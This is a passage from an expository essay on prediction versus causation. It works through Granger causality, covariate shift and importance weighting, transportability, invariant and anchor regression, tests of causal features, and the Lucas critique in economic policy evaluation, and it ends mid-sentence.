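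In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causality centred on time order. X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves the forecast of Y beyond what all other past information allows. Applying this definition exactly would require all the relevant information in the world, which nobody has. Hendry and Teräsvirta recount in *Clive Granger* (2013) that his practical version was to check whether removing a variable from a model makes its forecasts worse. They note that adding further variables can reverse the conclusion.

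A lagged common cause shows why Granger causality is not an effect. Suppose weather fronts pass one town an hour before another. Let Z be the strength of the front, X the rain in the first town and Y the rain in the second, again as deviations from average:

X_t = Z_(t−1) + noise
Y_t = Z_(t−2) + noise

All the noises and all the values of Z are independent with variance 1. The second town's own past doesn't help forecast Y, so a forecaster without X has an error of 2. Adding 0.5 times the first town's rain an hour earlier to the forecast reduces the error to 1.5. X therefore Granger-causes Y, but changing the rain in the first town would not change the rain in the second. If somebody set X at random with its usual variance, the forecaster that uses X would have an error of 2.5, and the one that ignores it would still have an error of 2. These are the same four risks as in the advertising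 example.

Peters and colleagues simulated a similar system 100 times, for 1,000 time steps each. Granger tests wrongly indicated that X causes Y, and when the hidden series changed slowly, they also indicated an effect of Y on X. Their own method, which checks whether a model's errors are independent of the other series, returned no answer. This result depended on the simulation's non-normal noise. Every method they tested failed when the noise was normal and the hidden series had no memory.

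In simulations, *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) found that hidden inputs with different delays produced false findings, while noise that reached both series at the same time did not. Some analysts check their results by rerunning the test on time-reversed data, but *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found that this cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

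Granger's test can also miss a real effect. Wünsche (2024), in *Time Series*, describes two series that each equal the other's previous value, so Y_t = X_(t−1) and X_t = Y_(t−1). Changing X would change Y one step later. But Y_t also equals Y_(t−2), so Y's past predicts it perfectly and X's past adds nothing. The test identifies the right links if nothing relevant is hidden, no variable affects another within the same time step, and no exact coincidence like this one occurs.

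Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, therefore call Granger-causal links only potentially causal, and extend the back-door criterion to time series to determine which effects the data identify. One of their examples shows that a forecaster can be right about one intervention and wrong about another. Add to the weather equations a third series W that raises X one step later, unit for unit. The best forecast of Y_t is then

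0.5 X_(t−1) − 0.5 W_(t−2)

because subtracting W's contribution to X leaves a better clue to the hidden Z. If somebody raises W by one unit, X rises by one unit a step later, the two terms cancel, and the forecaster correctly predicts no effect on Y. If somebody raises X directly, the same forecaster wrongly predicts an increase of 0.5. The hidden Z confounds X with Y but does not confound W with Y.

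Under stronger assumptions, time order can help find causes even when some common causes are hidden. The method in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing, 2020) uses only two independence tests for each candidate cause, but its guarantee holds only if the connections between the series meet certain restrictions.

### The case for the associational slope

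The slope of 1.5 is the better choice for someone who will never intervene and whose data will keep coming from the same process. The causal slope would raise the expected squared error by a third, from 1.5 to 2. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that such conservative predictions can limit the practical usefulness of causal parameters.

*Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) describes causal coefficients as those with the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the inputs. If somebody sets advertising to x, the forecaster with slope 1.5 has an expected squared error of 2 + 0.25x², which has no upper limit, while the error with the causal slope of 1 is 2 for every x.

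The best slope to use depends on how often people intervene. If a share q of future cases are interventions of ordinary size, the associational slope of 1.5 has an average error of 1.5 + q and a slope of 1 has an average error of 2, so the associational slope is better until half the cases are interventions. The best single slope is 1.5 − 0.5q, which lies between the two. Anchor regression offers a practical compromise of this kind. It uses outside variables that shift the system, and it interpolates between ordinary least squares and a method that relies only on the variation those variables cause.

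A forecast's accuracy depends on how other people set X, even if the forecaster never intervenes. If the firm's advertising became more erratic, raising the variance of the noise in X from 1 to 3, advertising would be a weaker indicator of demand. Both slopes would then have an error of 2, and with any more noise the causal slope would give better forecasts.

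## When does accuracy carry over to a changed distribution?

A forecaster can lose accuracy even if nobody runs an experiment. In the last example, the firm only advertised more erratically, and its old slope stopped being the best one. Moving to another town or serving older customers can also reduce accuracy. Two theories address when old results still apply. Statisticians developed the theory of covariate shift, and researchers who work with causal diagrams developed transportability.

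### Reweighting the records

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a forecaster of electricity use makes larger errors on hot days, and hot days are becoming more common:

| | Mild days | Hot days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old records | 90% | 10% |
| Share in the new climate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected squared error | 1 | 9 |
| Importance weight | 0.56 | 5 |

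On the old records, the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. In the new climate it will be 5. An analyst can calculate this without waiting for new outcomes, by giving each old record the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the input's probabilities before and after the change. The weighted average over the old records is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 9 = 5. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes out the general identity, which holds for any loss:

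E_new[loss] = E_old[w(X) · loss]

The weights make each input count in proportion to how often it occurs in the new distribution, and the outcomes for a given input follow the same distribution as before. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights, which the textbook does by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an input's weight is its odds of being new. A hot day is five times as likely to be new as old, so its weight is five.

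Weights can also improve how a model is fitted. Suppose average use is 10 units on mild days and 20 on hot days, and a simple model forecasts the same number every day. The best number is 11 for the old climate and 15 for the new one, and a weighted fit to the old records gives 15. A model with a separate number for each kind of day gives 10 and 20 with or without weights. Only the first model is misspecified. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proved that the ratio of densities is the best weight for misspecified models in large samples. For well-specified models, the later result by Ge and colleagues implies that weighting cannot improve much on an ordinary fit.

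Weighting makes the error estimate noisier. In 100 old records, the ten hot days carry half the total weight, and by the usual formula the weighted sample is only as informative as 36 unweighted records. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a more stable variant that divides by a mixture of the old and new probabilities. With an equal mixture, the hot days' weight falls from 5 to 1.67. This reduces the noise but biases the estimated error, which is 2.6 instead of the correct 5 after the weights are rescaled to average one.

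Reweighting fails if the new inputs include some that never occurred before. Suppose the new climate has 40% mild days, 40% hot days and 20% extremely hot days, and the records contain no extremely hot days. The weighted sum over the records is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4, no matter how large the forecaster's errors are in extreme heat. The identity therefore requires overlap, meaning that any set of inputs with positive probability in the new distribution must also have positive probability in the old one. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires this only of a summary of the inputs that retains everything relevant to the outcome. For example, calendar dates never recur, but if only temperature and the day of the week matter, only those need to overlap.

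Overlap can hold formally and still be useless in practice. In the slow series, where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, any pair of values is possible if the noise is normal. But without an intervention, the last two values differ by more than one standard deviation of the series in only about one case in 640. After an intervention that sets the last value independently, they do so in 48% of cases. Reweighting would have to use a few rare records to represent almost half of the new distribution, and the weights have infinite variance.

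### Which interventions are covariate shifts

If X is not an effect of Y and the two have no common cause, an intervention on X doesn't change P(Y | X), only how often each value of X occurs. Vankadara and colleagues therefore treat prediction under intervention as a special case of covariate shift, in which interventions can produce only some of the possible new input distributions.

The shop's records illustrate the same point if they also show which weeks are holiday weeks. If the owner charges the high price all year, 80% of weeks will be ordinary weeks at that price and 20% will be holiday weeks. In the records, ordinary weeks at the high price make up 5% of all weeks, and holiday weeks at the high price make up 15%.

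| Recorded weeks | Old share | New share | Weight | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high price | 5% | 80% | 16 | 80 |
| Holiday, high price | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 180 |
| All low-price weeks | 80% | 0% | 0 | – |

The weighted average of sales is 0.05 × 16 × 80 + 0.15 × 1.33 × 180 = 100, the same figure that back-door adjustment gave. Each positive weight is one divided by the chance of a high price in that kind of week. Analysts use similar weights to evaluate a new decision rule from old records.

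Without the calendar, the weights don't correct the error estimate at all. If the owner charges the high price as often as before but in randomly chosen weeks, the distribution of prices stays the same and every weight is 1. The forecaster that predicts the recorded averages therefore still has a weighted error of 844, although its true error is now 2,356. The intervention has changed P(Y | X), which an analyst who monitors only the inputs would not notice.

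### Carrying an effect to another population

Importance weights assume that P(Y | X) is stable. Transportability starts from a causal diagram and asks what is stable, given which mechanisms differ between two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose organizers want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where they can only observe. The trial reports results by age group, and New Yorkers are older. With made-up recovery rates:

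| | Young | Old | Los Angeles (70% young) | New York (40% young) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60% | 30% | 51% | 42% |
| Untreated | 50% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Effect | 10 points | 20 points | 13 points | 16 points |

The New York column uses the Los Angeles recovery rates and the New York age shares:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is the age group and the asterisk marks New York. For treated patients, the formula gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. Applying the Los Angeles effect to New York unchanged would understate the benefit by three percentage points.

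The formula is right only if age-specific recovery rates are the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit with a selection diagram, which adds square nodes, labelled S, to the ordinary causal diagram. An arrow runs from an S node to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In the example, S points to age. Omitting an arrow from S to recovery assumes that New Yorkers of a given age respond to the treatment as people of the same age in Los Angeles do.

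We can then use the diagram to check whether the formula applies. We first delete all arrows into X, because the trial sets X. If the measured variables Z, together with X, block every remaining path from S to Y, Pearl and Bareinboim call Z "S-admissible". The transport formula holds if Z is S-admissible and consists of variables measured before treatment. Age is S-admissible because the only path from S to recovery goes through age.

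Differences in who chooses the treatment don't matter for this purpose, because they correspond to an arrow from S into X, which the deletion removes. They can still affect a forecaster trained on observed treatment and recovery. If New Yorkers seek treatment earlier in their illness, the association between treatment and recovery will differ between the cities even though the effect is the same.

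Age affects recovery, and the formula can fail if the trial recorded only a proxy for age. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of language proficiency, which tends to go with age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. Suppose proficiency is higher in New York. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier and the age distributions are equal, the Los Angeles effect applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted effect is wrong for New York. The analyst cannot use the distribution of treatment, proficiency and recovery to tell these cases apart, and so has to know why the populations differ.

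A variable that the treatment affects needs a different formula. Suppose a drug acts on heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, and cholesterol responds differently to the drug in the new population. The weights must then be the probabilities of each cholesterol level *under treatment* in the new population, P\*(z | do(x)). If nothing confounds the drug with cholesterol there, these equal P\*(z | x), and observational data are enough to estimate them without a second trial.

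### A case where transfer is impossible

Proving that an effect cannot transfer requires two models that fit the selection diagram and all the available data but imply different effects in the new population. The two advertising models from the previous section are such a pair. Firm A has run an experiment and knows that a unit of advertising raises its sales by one unit. Firm B has only records, in which sales rise by 1.5 units per unit of advertising. Hidden demand may affect both advertising and sales. What determines sales may also differ between the firms, so S points to sales in the diagram.

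Firm B's effect is 1 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Both models reproduce B's records, and neither conflicts with A's experiment, because the diagram allows the firms' sales mechanisms to differ. No amount of data from A's experiment can therefore determine B's effect. B's own records would be enough if B could rule out hidden common causes. Alternatively, A's result would apply to B if B could assume that sales arise in the same way at both firms, including the distribution of demand.

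Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that decides such questions for any selection diagram. The analyst no longer has to work out the derivation but still has to supply the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing it takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram of one population, because the analyst must also judge where two populations differ.

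### Learning what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) tries to learn the stable relationships from data collected in several settings. It uses the fact that a causal model of Y keeps predicting equally well when somebody intervenes on its inputs. The method, invariant causal prediction, tests every set of candidate inputs, keeps the sets whose relationship with Y is the same in all settings, and reports only the inputs that belong to every set it kept. If the mechanism that produces Y is constant and the data include all the direct causes of Y, the method keeps the true set of causes with high probability. When it does, every input it reports is a cause.

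Consider a chain that estimates each shop's sales Y before the accounts arrive, from its advertising X and its restocking orders W, which follow sales:

Y = X + noise of variance 1
W = Y + noise

In one town the noise in W has variance 1, and the best estimate of sales is 0.5X + 0.5W. In another town managers reorder more haphazardly, so the noise has variance 4 and the best estimate is 0.8X + 0.2W. Because the estimate changes, the set containing both inputs fails the test. If advertising is also more variable in the second town, orders alone and the empty set fail too, and the method identifies advertising as the only cause. But if advertising has the same distribution in both towns, so do sales, and the empty set passes. The method then identifies no causes, because no input belongs to every set that passes.

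Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the method often returns an empty set, or very few of the causes, when the settings are too similar or a hidden variable confounds Y.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) presents a method for a single time series that does not require knowing when one setting ended and the next began. The method assumes that the series contains both undisturbed and disturbed periods, and looks for a set of inputs whose relationship with the outcome does not change over time.

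### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, the compromise between least squares and causal coefficients, gives up the search for exact invariance. Its outside variable A, the anchor, might be the location or the time span in which the data arose. Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the forecast error into a part that A predicts and a remainder, and minimize

E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part that A predicts)²]

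With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a heavier penalty on errors that vary with the anchor A. The main theorem is that, in linear models, the expression equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts that lie in the directions in which A has moved the system and are at most √γ times the anchor's usual strength.

In their example, H is hidden, the noises and H have variance 1, and A is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

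X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

The true effect of X is 1, and least squares gives a slope of 1.67. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives 1.29. If a constant shift t replaces A in the equation for X, the expected squared errors work out as follows:

| Slope | As recorded | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares) | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 1.29 (anchor, γ = 5) | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
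| 1 (true effect) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope is better than least squares only for shifts larger than 2, and better than the anchor slope only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how large future interventions will be, which cannot be learned from the records.

If the anchor affects Y or H directly, anchor regression no longer recovers the causal effect as γ grows, but its guarantee about forecast errors still holds. The causal slope has no comparable guarantee if something other than X shifts. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the hidden variable shifts, forecasts based on the direct causal effect are worse than least-squares forecasts at every shift strength.

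### Sixteen tests of causal features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models restricted to the causes of an outcome predict more accurately in a new population, as the theory might suggest. They used 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

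They sorted the features by hand, using published research and medical advice. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" group added features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and a result of the disease. The anti-causal features, those caused by diabetes, included high blood pressure. They then trained about 42,000 models, including gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for causal invariance.

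Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models' accuracy fell less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. The invariance methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

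Mistakes in sorting the features could explain this result, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check. The conclusion held when they moved single features in or out of the groups and when they tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only exceptions were in one task, predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is almost certainly a cause.

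The causal models used only five of 7,491 features in the two intensive-care tasks, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the majority outcome. This weakens the experiment as a test of stability, but the models with arguably causal features had far more information and still did no better than the models that used every feature.

### Why a new population differs from an intervention

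Testing a model on a new population leaves the link between a disease and its symptoms largely intact. For example, people with diabetes tend to have high blood pressure in every racial group, so blood pressure still helps predict diabetes when a model trained on one group is applied to another. If doctors lowered everyone's blood pressure with a drug, the diabetes would remain, but blood pressure would be much less useful for predicting it, because intervening on a symptom breaks its link to the disease.

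The restocking example shows how much this matters. The table compares two forecasters fitted in the first town, where advertising has variance 1:

| Situation | Advertising only | Advertising and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Same town | 1 | 0.5 |
| New town, noise in orders doubled | 1 | 0.75 |
| New town, noise in orders quadrupled | 1 | 1.25 |
| Head office sets orders at random, with their usual variance | 1 | 2 |

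The forecaster that uses only the cause has the same error everywhere, as expected from theory. But the other forecaster is more accurate in a new town until the noise variance in orders triples. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features generalize best only after a strong shift. They also point out that under covariate shift with overlap, where domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best possible classifier for one domain is the best for all. In that situation, leaving out an informative feature can only reduce accuracy.

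Populations can also differ in the causal mechanism. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. In a selection diagram, this difference would appear as an arrow from S to the outcome, and a model built on causes would not be guaranteed to stay accurate in the new population.

These results are therefore strong evidence against choosing causal features as a general method for new populations. They are not estimates of G, because nobody intervened on a feature in any of the 16 tasks.

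### Replies and newer results

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements for three tasks with large differences between the models. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most, while many non-causal features' relationships changed little or not at all. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables confounded the relationships. They also simulated data in which the non-causal features' relationship with the outcome reversed sign in the new domain, and the causal model performed best there.

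The reply is a better defense of the theory than of the practice. Most analysts have to guess which features are causes, and they lack data on some confounders. A complete reversal of sign is also an extreme shift, and the simulation doesn't show that real populations differ in this way. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) turns the condition into a criterion for choosing benchmarks. A dataset can reveal an advantage of causal features only if the other correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. The paper reports that datasets with such reversals lack the usual strong link between accuracy in the old and new domains.

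That link also holds in recent models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine large models that had been pretrained on many tables. It used three datasets from the collection that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. All nine models lost accuracy in new domains. Models pretrained on real data were more accurate there than those pretrained on synthetic data, but both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy, so the real-data models' advantage came from fitting the original domain better.

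The most favourable recent result for causal methods comes from *CAFE* (2026), which uses an estimated causal graph to guide the automatic construction of new features but doesn't restrict the model to causes. In simulated shifts that left the mechanisms intact, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods, though such shifts suit a causal method by design. In census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the model moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. One correlation-based method did worse than the raw features in two of these three shifts. These results are evidence that causal guidance can improve feature construction, but they don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested the exclusion of non-causal features.

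An analyst who has a few outcomes from the new setting has better options than using only the causes or using every feature. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plenty of data from the old setting, a few labelled cases from the new one, and a list of feature sets that might be stable. For skin cancer, the list might contain one set with only the causes and another that adds a symptom, which may or may not depend on the population. Their procedure fits a model to the old data for each set and uses the new cases to discard the worse models. If none of them predicts nearly as well as a model trained only on the new cases, the procedure returns that model.

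They prove that the number of new cases this requires is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the best model and its rivals, and that no method can reliably do better. In the restocking example, the two forecasters' errors differ by 0.25 if the noise variance in orders is 4, but by only 0.025 if it is 3.1. At the lower variance, telling them apart would take about ten times as many new cases from the second town. A large shift makes the right choice both easier to find and more valuable. After a small shift, the analyst may be unable to tell which forecaster is better, but would lose little by choosing wrongly.

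## What did economists conclude about choosing policy with forecasting models?

By the 1970s, economists had built large forecasting models of national economies, and governments used them to simulate untried policies. Users took a model's good forecasts as evidence that it could predict the effects of a new policy. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the qualities that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for judging policies.

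People base their decisions on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the model's coefficients. His objection therefore applies even if there are no hidden common causes and an analyst knows the true coefficients. In transportability terms, the economy before the policy change and the economy after it are two settings with different mechanisms.

### A price-setting rule that depends on the central bank

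Suppose half of a country's firms fix their prices a year in advance and raise them by the inflation they expect. The other half raise prices during the year at the rate of demand growth, which the central bank steers. Let π be inflation, s the price rises fixed in advance and m demand growth:

π_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_t

m_t = (1 − φ) π_(t−1) + noise

The number φ measures how strongly the bank reacts to last year's inflation. The firms know the bank's rule, so their expectation has to satisfy E[π_t] = 0.5 E[π_t] + 0.5 (1 − φ) π_(t−1). Solving this gives their price-setting rule:

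s_t = (1 − φ) π_(t−1)

If φ is 0.2, an analyst who compares these firms' price rises with past inflation will find a coefficient of 0.8. The estimate is exactly right, and no forecaster could do better while the bank's rule stays the same.

The bank now announces that it will react more strongly, with φ = 0.6. The analyst changes the bank's equation and keeps the firms' coefficient at 0.8, which implies that inflation each year will be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times the previous year's. But the firms have heard the announcement and lower their own coefficient to 0.4, so the true figure is 0.4. Starting from inflation of 10%, and with no further noise:

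| Inflation (%) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| New rule, as the analyst predicts | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| New rule, actual | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

In the first year the analyst predicts only half of the policy's effect. The mistake was to treat the firms' equation as autonomous.

Even a randomized experiment might not have revealed the problem, because the effect of changing demand depends on whether people expect the change. If the bank had added random surprises to demand, each extra point would have raised that year's inflation by half a point, since half the firms had already fixed their prices. An extra point that all firms know about in advance raises inflation by a full point.

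### Lucas's own cases

Much of the policy debate at the time concerned the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, output rises only if prices rise by more than suppliers expected. Suppose a surprise of one point raises output by 1%, and half of any inflation usually persists into the next year. Measured as deviations from average, the records will then fit

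output = inflation − 0.5 × last year's inflation

An analyst who raises inflation by four points in both terms would predict a permanent 2% gain in output. But suppliers would come to expect the higher inflation, and the gain would disappear.

Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The leading estimates treated any credit as permanent, although governments often want a temporary one, to make firms invest sooner. He showed that the effect of switching on a credit is proportional to

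1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that a credit in force continues next year, and q is the chance that the government introduces one if there is none. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a permanent credit that nobody expected (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, which is about 4.5 times as large.

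This need not make ordinary forecasts inaccurate. Lucas acknowledged that forecasters were doing well and would probably improve. They kept re-estimating their models and correcting for recent errors, so they could follow drifting coefficients without knowing why they drifted. To evaluate policies, Lucas proposed estimating how the coefficients depend on the policy rule, and comparing only rules that the public understands. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

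According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the critique also applies to this remedy, which Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended. The remedy compares two rules as if people expected each to last forever, but when the government is about to switch rules, people may expect it to switch again. If the firms in the example thought the bank was equally likely to keep its old rule or adopt the new one, inflation in the first year would be 5%, halfway between the analyst's prediction and the result if they fully believed in the new rule.

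### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

Economists call a variable exogenous if they can take it as given when they study something else. *Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1979) made the definition depend on the purpose of the analysis, so a variable is exogenous if taking it as given loses no information relevant to that purpose. The version published in 1983 distinguishes three grades of exogeneity.

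| Grade | What it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Estimating the coefficients of interest | The process that sets the variable carries no information about those coefficients |
| Strong | Forecasting the outcome from forecasts of the variable | Weak exogeneity, and past outcomes do not help predict the variable |
| Super | Predicting the effect of a new policy for the variable | Weak exogeneity, and the coefficients do not change when the policy does |

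Under the bank's old rule, inflation follows π_t = 0.4 π_(t−1) + 0.5 m_t, and demand growth m is not exogenous in any of the three senses. The coefficient on past inflation, 0.4, is half of the 0.8 in the bank's rule, so an analyst who ignores that rule loses information about the coefficient. Past inflation also helps predict demand growth, because the bank reacts to past inflation. When φ rises to 0.6, the coefficient on past inflation falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

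Neither strong exogeneity nor super exogeneity implies the other. A variable can be strongly exogenous, and so meet every requirement for forecasting, but still be unsuitable for policy analysis because it isn't super exogenous. A central bank's policy variable can be super exogenous without being strongly exogenous if the bank reacts to past inflation but its choice of rule doesn't affect the coefficients that describe other people's behavior.

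Analysts can test for super exogeneity if policy has changed before. Hendry and Santos, in *An automatic test of super exogeneity*, search for abrupt shifts in the process that sets the policy variable, then check whether the equation for the outcome also shifts on those dates. If it does, its coefficients probably depend on the policy. The test concentrates on shifts in averages because other changes are hard to detect. Passing it is only weak evidence that the coefficients would stay the same under a kind of policy that nobody has tried.

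### Bad forecasts from a useful model

Lucas warned that a model can forecast well and still mislead about policy. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, added that a model may predict a policy's effects correctly even if its forecasts are poor. In their view, most systematic forecast failures come from shifts in averages, which may leave those effects unchanged.

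Suppose consumer spending equals 100 + 2x, where x is the tax rebate. The rebate has been 10, so spending has been 120. A shock then lowers the constant from 100 to 80, and spending falls to 100. The government is considering raising the rebate to 15, which would bring spending to 110.

| Forecaster | Rebate stays at 10 (actual 100) | Rebate rises to 15 (actual 110) | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
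| Old equation | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| Same as last quarter | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Last quarter plus the old equation's effect | 100 | 110 | 10 |

The old equation's forecasts are off by 20 in both cases, but it predicts the rebate's effect exactly. Repeating last quarter's figure gives a perfect forecast if nothing changes, though it doesn't help in choosing a rebate.

Hendry and Mizon describe a finance minister who sees the best available forecast, dislikes it and introduces a major new policy. If the forecast came from a device that contains no policy variables, it would stay the same despite the new policy, which nobody would find credible. They propose the combination in the bottom row, which adds the policy effect from the economic model to the forecast from the device that adapts to past shifts.

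*Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) describes a real case. A 1984 British law allowed banks to pay interest on checking accounts, and holdings of narrowly defined money rose by more than 40% in a couple of years. Equations that explained these holdings by the interest available elsewhere failed badly. When economists subtracted the interest the accounts now paid from the interest available elsewhere, the same equations remained stable. A forecaster that repeated the latest growth rate also avoided the failure, but it contained no information about how interest rates affect the demand for money.

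In their 1999 paper, Hendry and Mizon tested the idea on British consumer spending. A model that left out inflation failed a forecasting test for 1974–76, after the oil crisis, while a simple time-series model passed. They then simulated a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5%, treating a fuller model as the truth. The model without inflation predicted a response close to the true one, but the time-series model predicted none. Over the first four quarters after the tax cut, the time-series forecasts were off by 2.27% on average. Adding the response predicted by the model without inflation reduced this to 0.10%. Over eight quarters, the correction did not help. The average error was 1.48% without it and 1.61% in the opposite direction with it.

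The simulation generated its outcomes from a model with fixed coefficients, so it leaves out the behaviour that Lucas worried about. It proves that a model can fail at forecasting and still be right about policy, but not that such models usually are. Hendry and Mizon accept that a policy model is invalid if it gets the causes wrong, if the link from the policy to its target is not autonomous, or if its coefficients change with the policy.

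A wrong estimate of a policy's effect can still be better than no estimate. It is closer to the truth than zero if it has the right sign and is less than double the true effect. The analyst's prediction for the central bank's new rule meets both conditions in the first year, when it is half the true effect.

### Learning from policy surprises

Christopher Sims instead started from vector autoregressions. Leamer (1985) recounts that Sims's work on money and income challenged the older doctrine that causal inference needs a model and prior ideas about the direction of causes. But economists still need some prior ideas to predict the effect of a policy from an autoregression.

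Take an autoregression for monthly inflation and the interest rate. Its forecast errors, u_π and u_i, mix several underlying shocks, such as a jump in oil prices and an unexpected decision by the central bank. Suppose both errors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Perhaps the bank reacts to inflation within the month, while inflation takes longer to react to the bank:

u_i = 0.5 u_π + policy shock

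In that case, an unexpected rate rise has no immediate effect on inflation. Or perhaps the bank moves first and inflation responds within the month:

u_π = 0.5 u_i + other shock

Now an unexpected rise of one point immediately raises inflation by half a point. Both versions imply the same distribution of the data, so forecast accuracy cannot help the analyst choose between them. With n variables, the errors provide n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, but the n shocks have n² unknown immediate effects on the variables. The analyst has to supply the other n(n − 1)/2 restrictions from outside the data. An autoregression with such restrictions is called structural, and analysts use it to trace how each identified shock affects every variable over time.

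Those effects show what happens when policy departs from its usual rule, but governments often want to compare rules. In 1995, Sims and Tao Zha proposed imitating a new rule with a new surprise in each period. In the central bank example, surprises of −4, −2.4 and −1.44 points would make demand follow the new rule for three years. But firms would not expect them, so inflation would be 6%, 3.6% and 2.2%, the same wrong numbers the analyst predicted.

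### Predicting a different rule

Many economists responded to Lucas by building detailed models of how households and firms make decisions, but the predictions can be wrong if the model misdescribes those decisions. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that in a broad class of linear models, the measured effects of policy shocks are enough to predict what would happen under a different policy rule. Their method requires news shocks, in which people learn in advance that policy will depart from the current rule.

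Suppose the bank keeps its old rule but announces at the outset that demand growth will be 4 points below what the rule prescribes in the first year, 1.6 below in the second and 0.64 below in the third. Past announcements have shown that each such point lowers inflation by 1 point in the year it applies to, 0.8 a year later and 0.64 the year after that. Subtracting these effects from inflation under the old rule gives:

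Year 1: 8 − 4 = 4

Year 2: 6.4 − 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6

Year 3: 5.12 − 2.56 − 1.28 − 0.64 = 0.64

These are the true results of the new rule. The analyst did not need to know how firms set prices, because firms respond to what they expect the bank to do, not to its reasons for doing it.

In general, let x be the path of the outcomes and z the path of the policy instrument under the old rule, and let Θ_x and Θ_z contain the effects of news shocks on each. If the new rule requires A_x x + A_z z = 0, the analyst looks for the list of shocks ν that satisfies

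A_x (x + Θ_x ν) + A_z (z + Θ_z ν) = 0

and reads off the outcomes x + Θ_x ν. The result rests on three assumptions:

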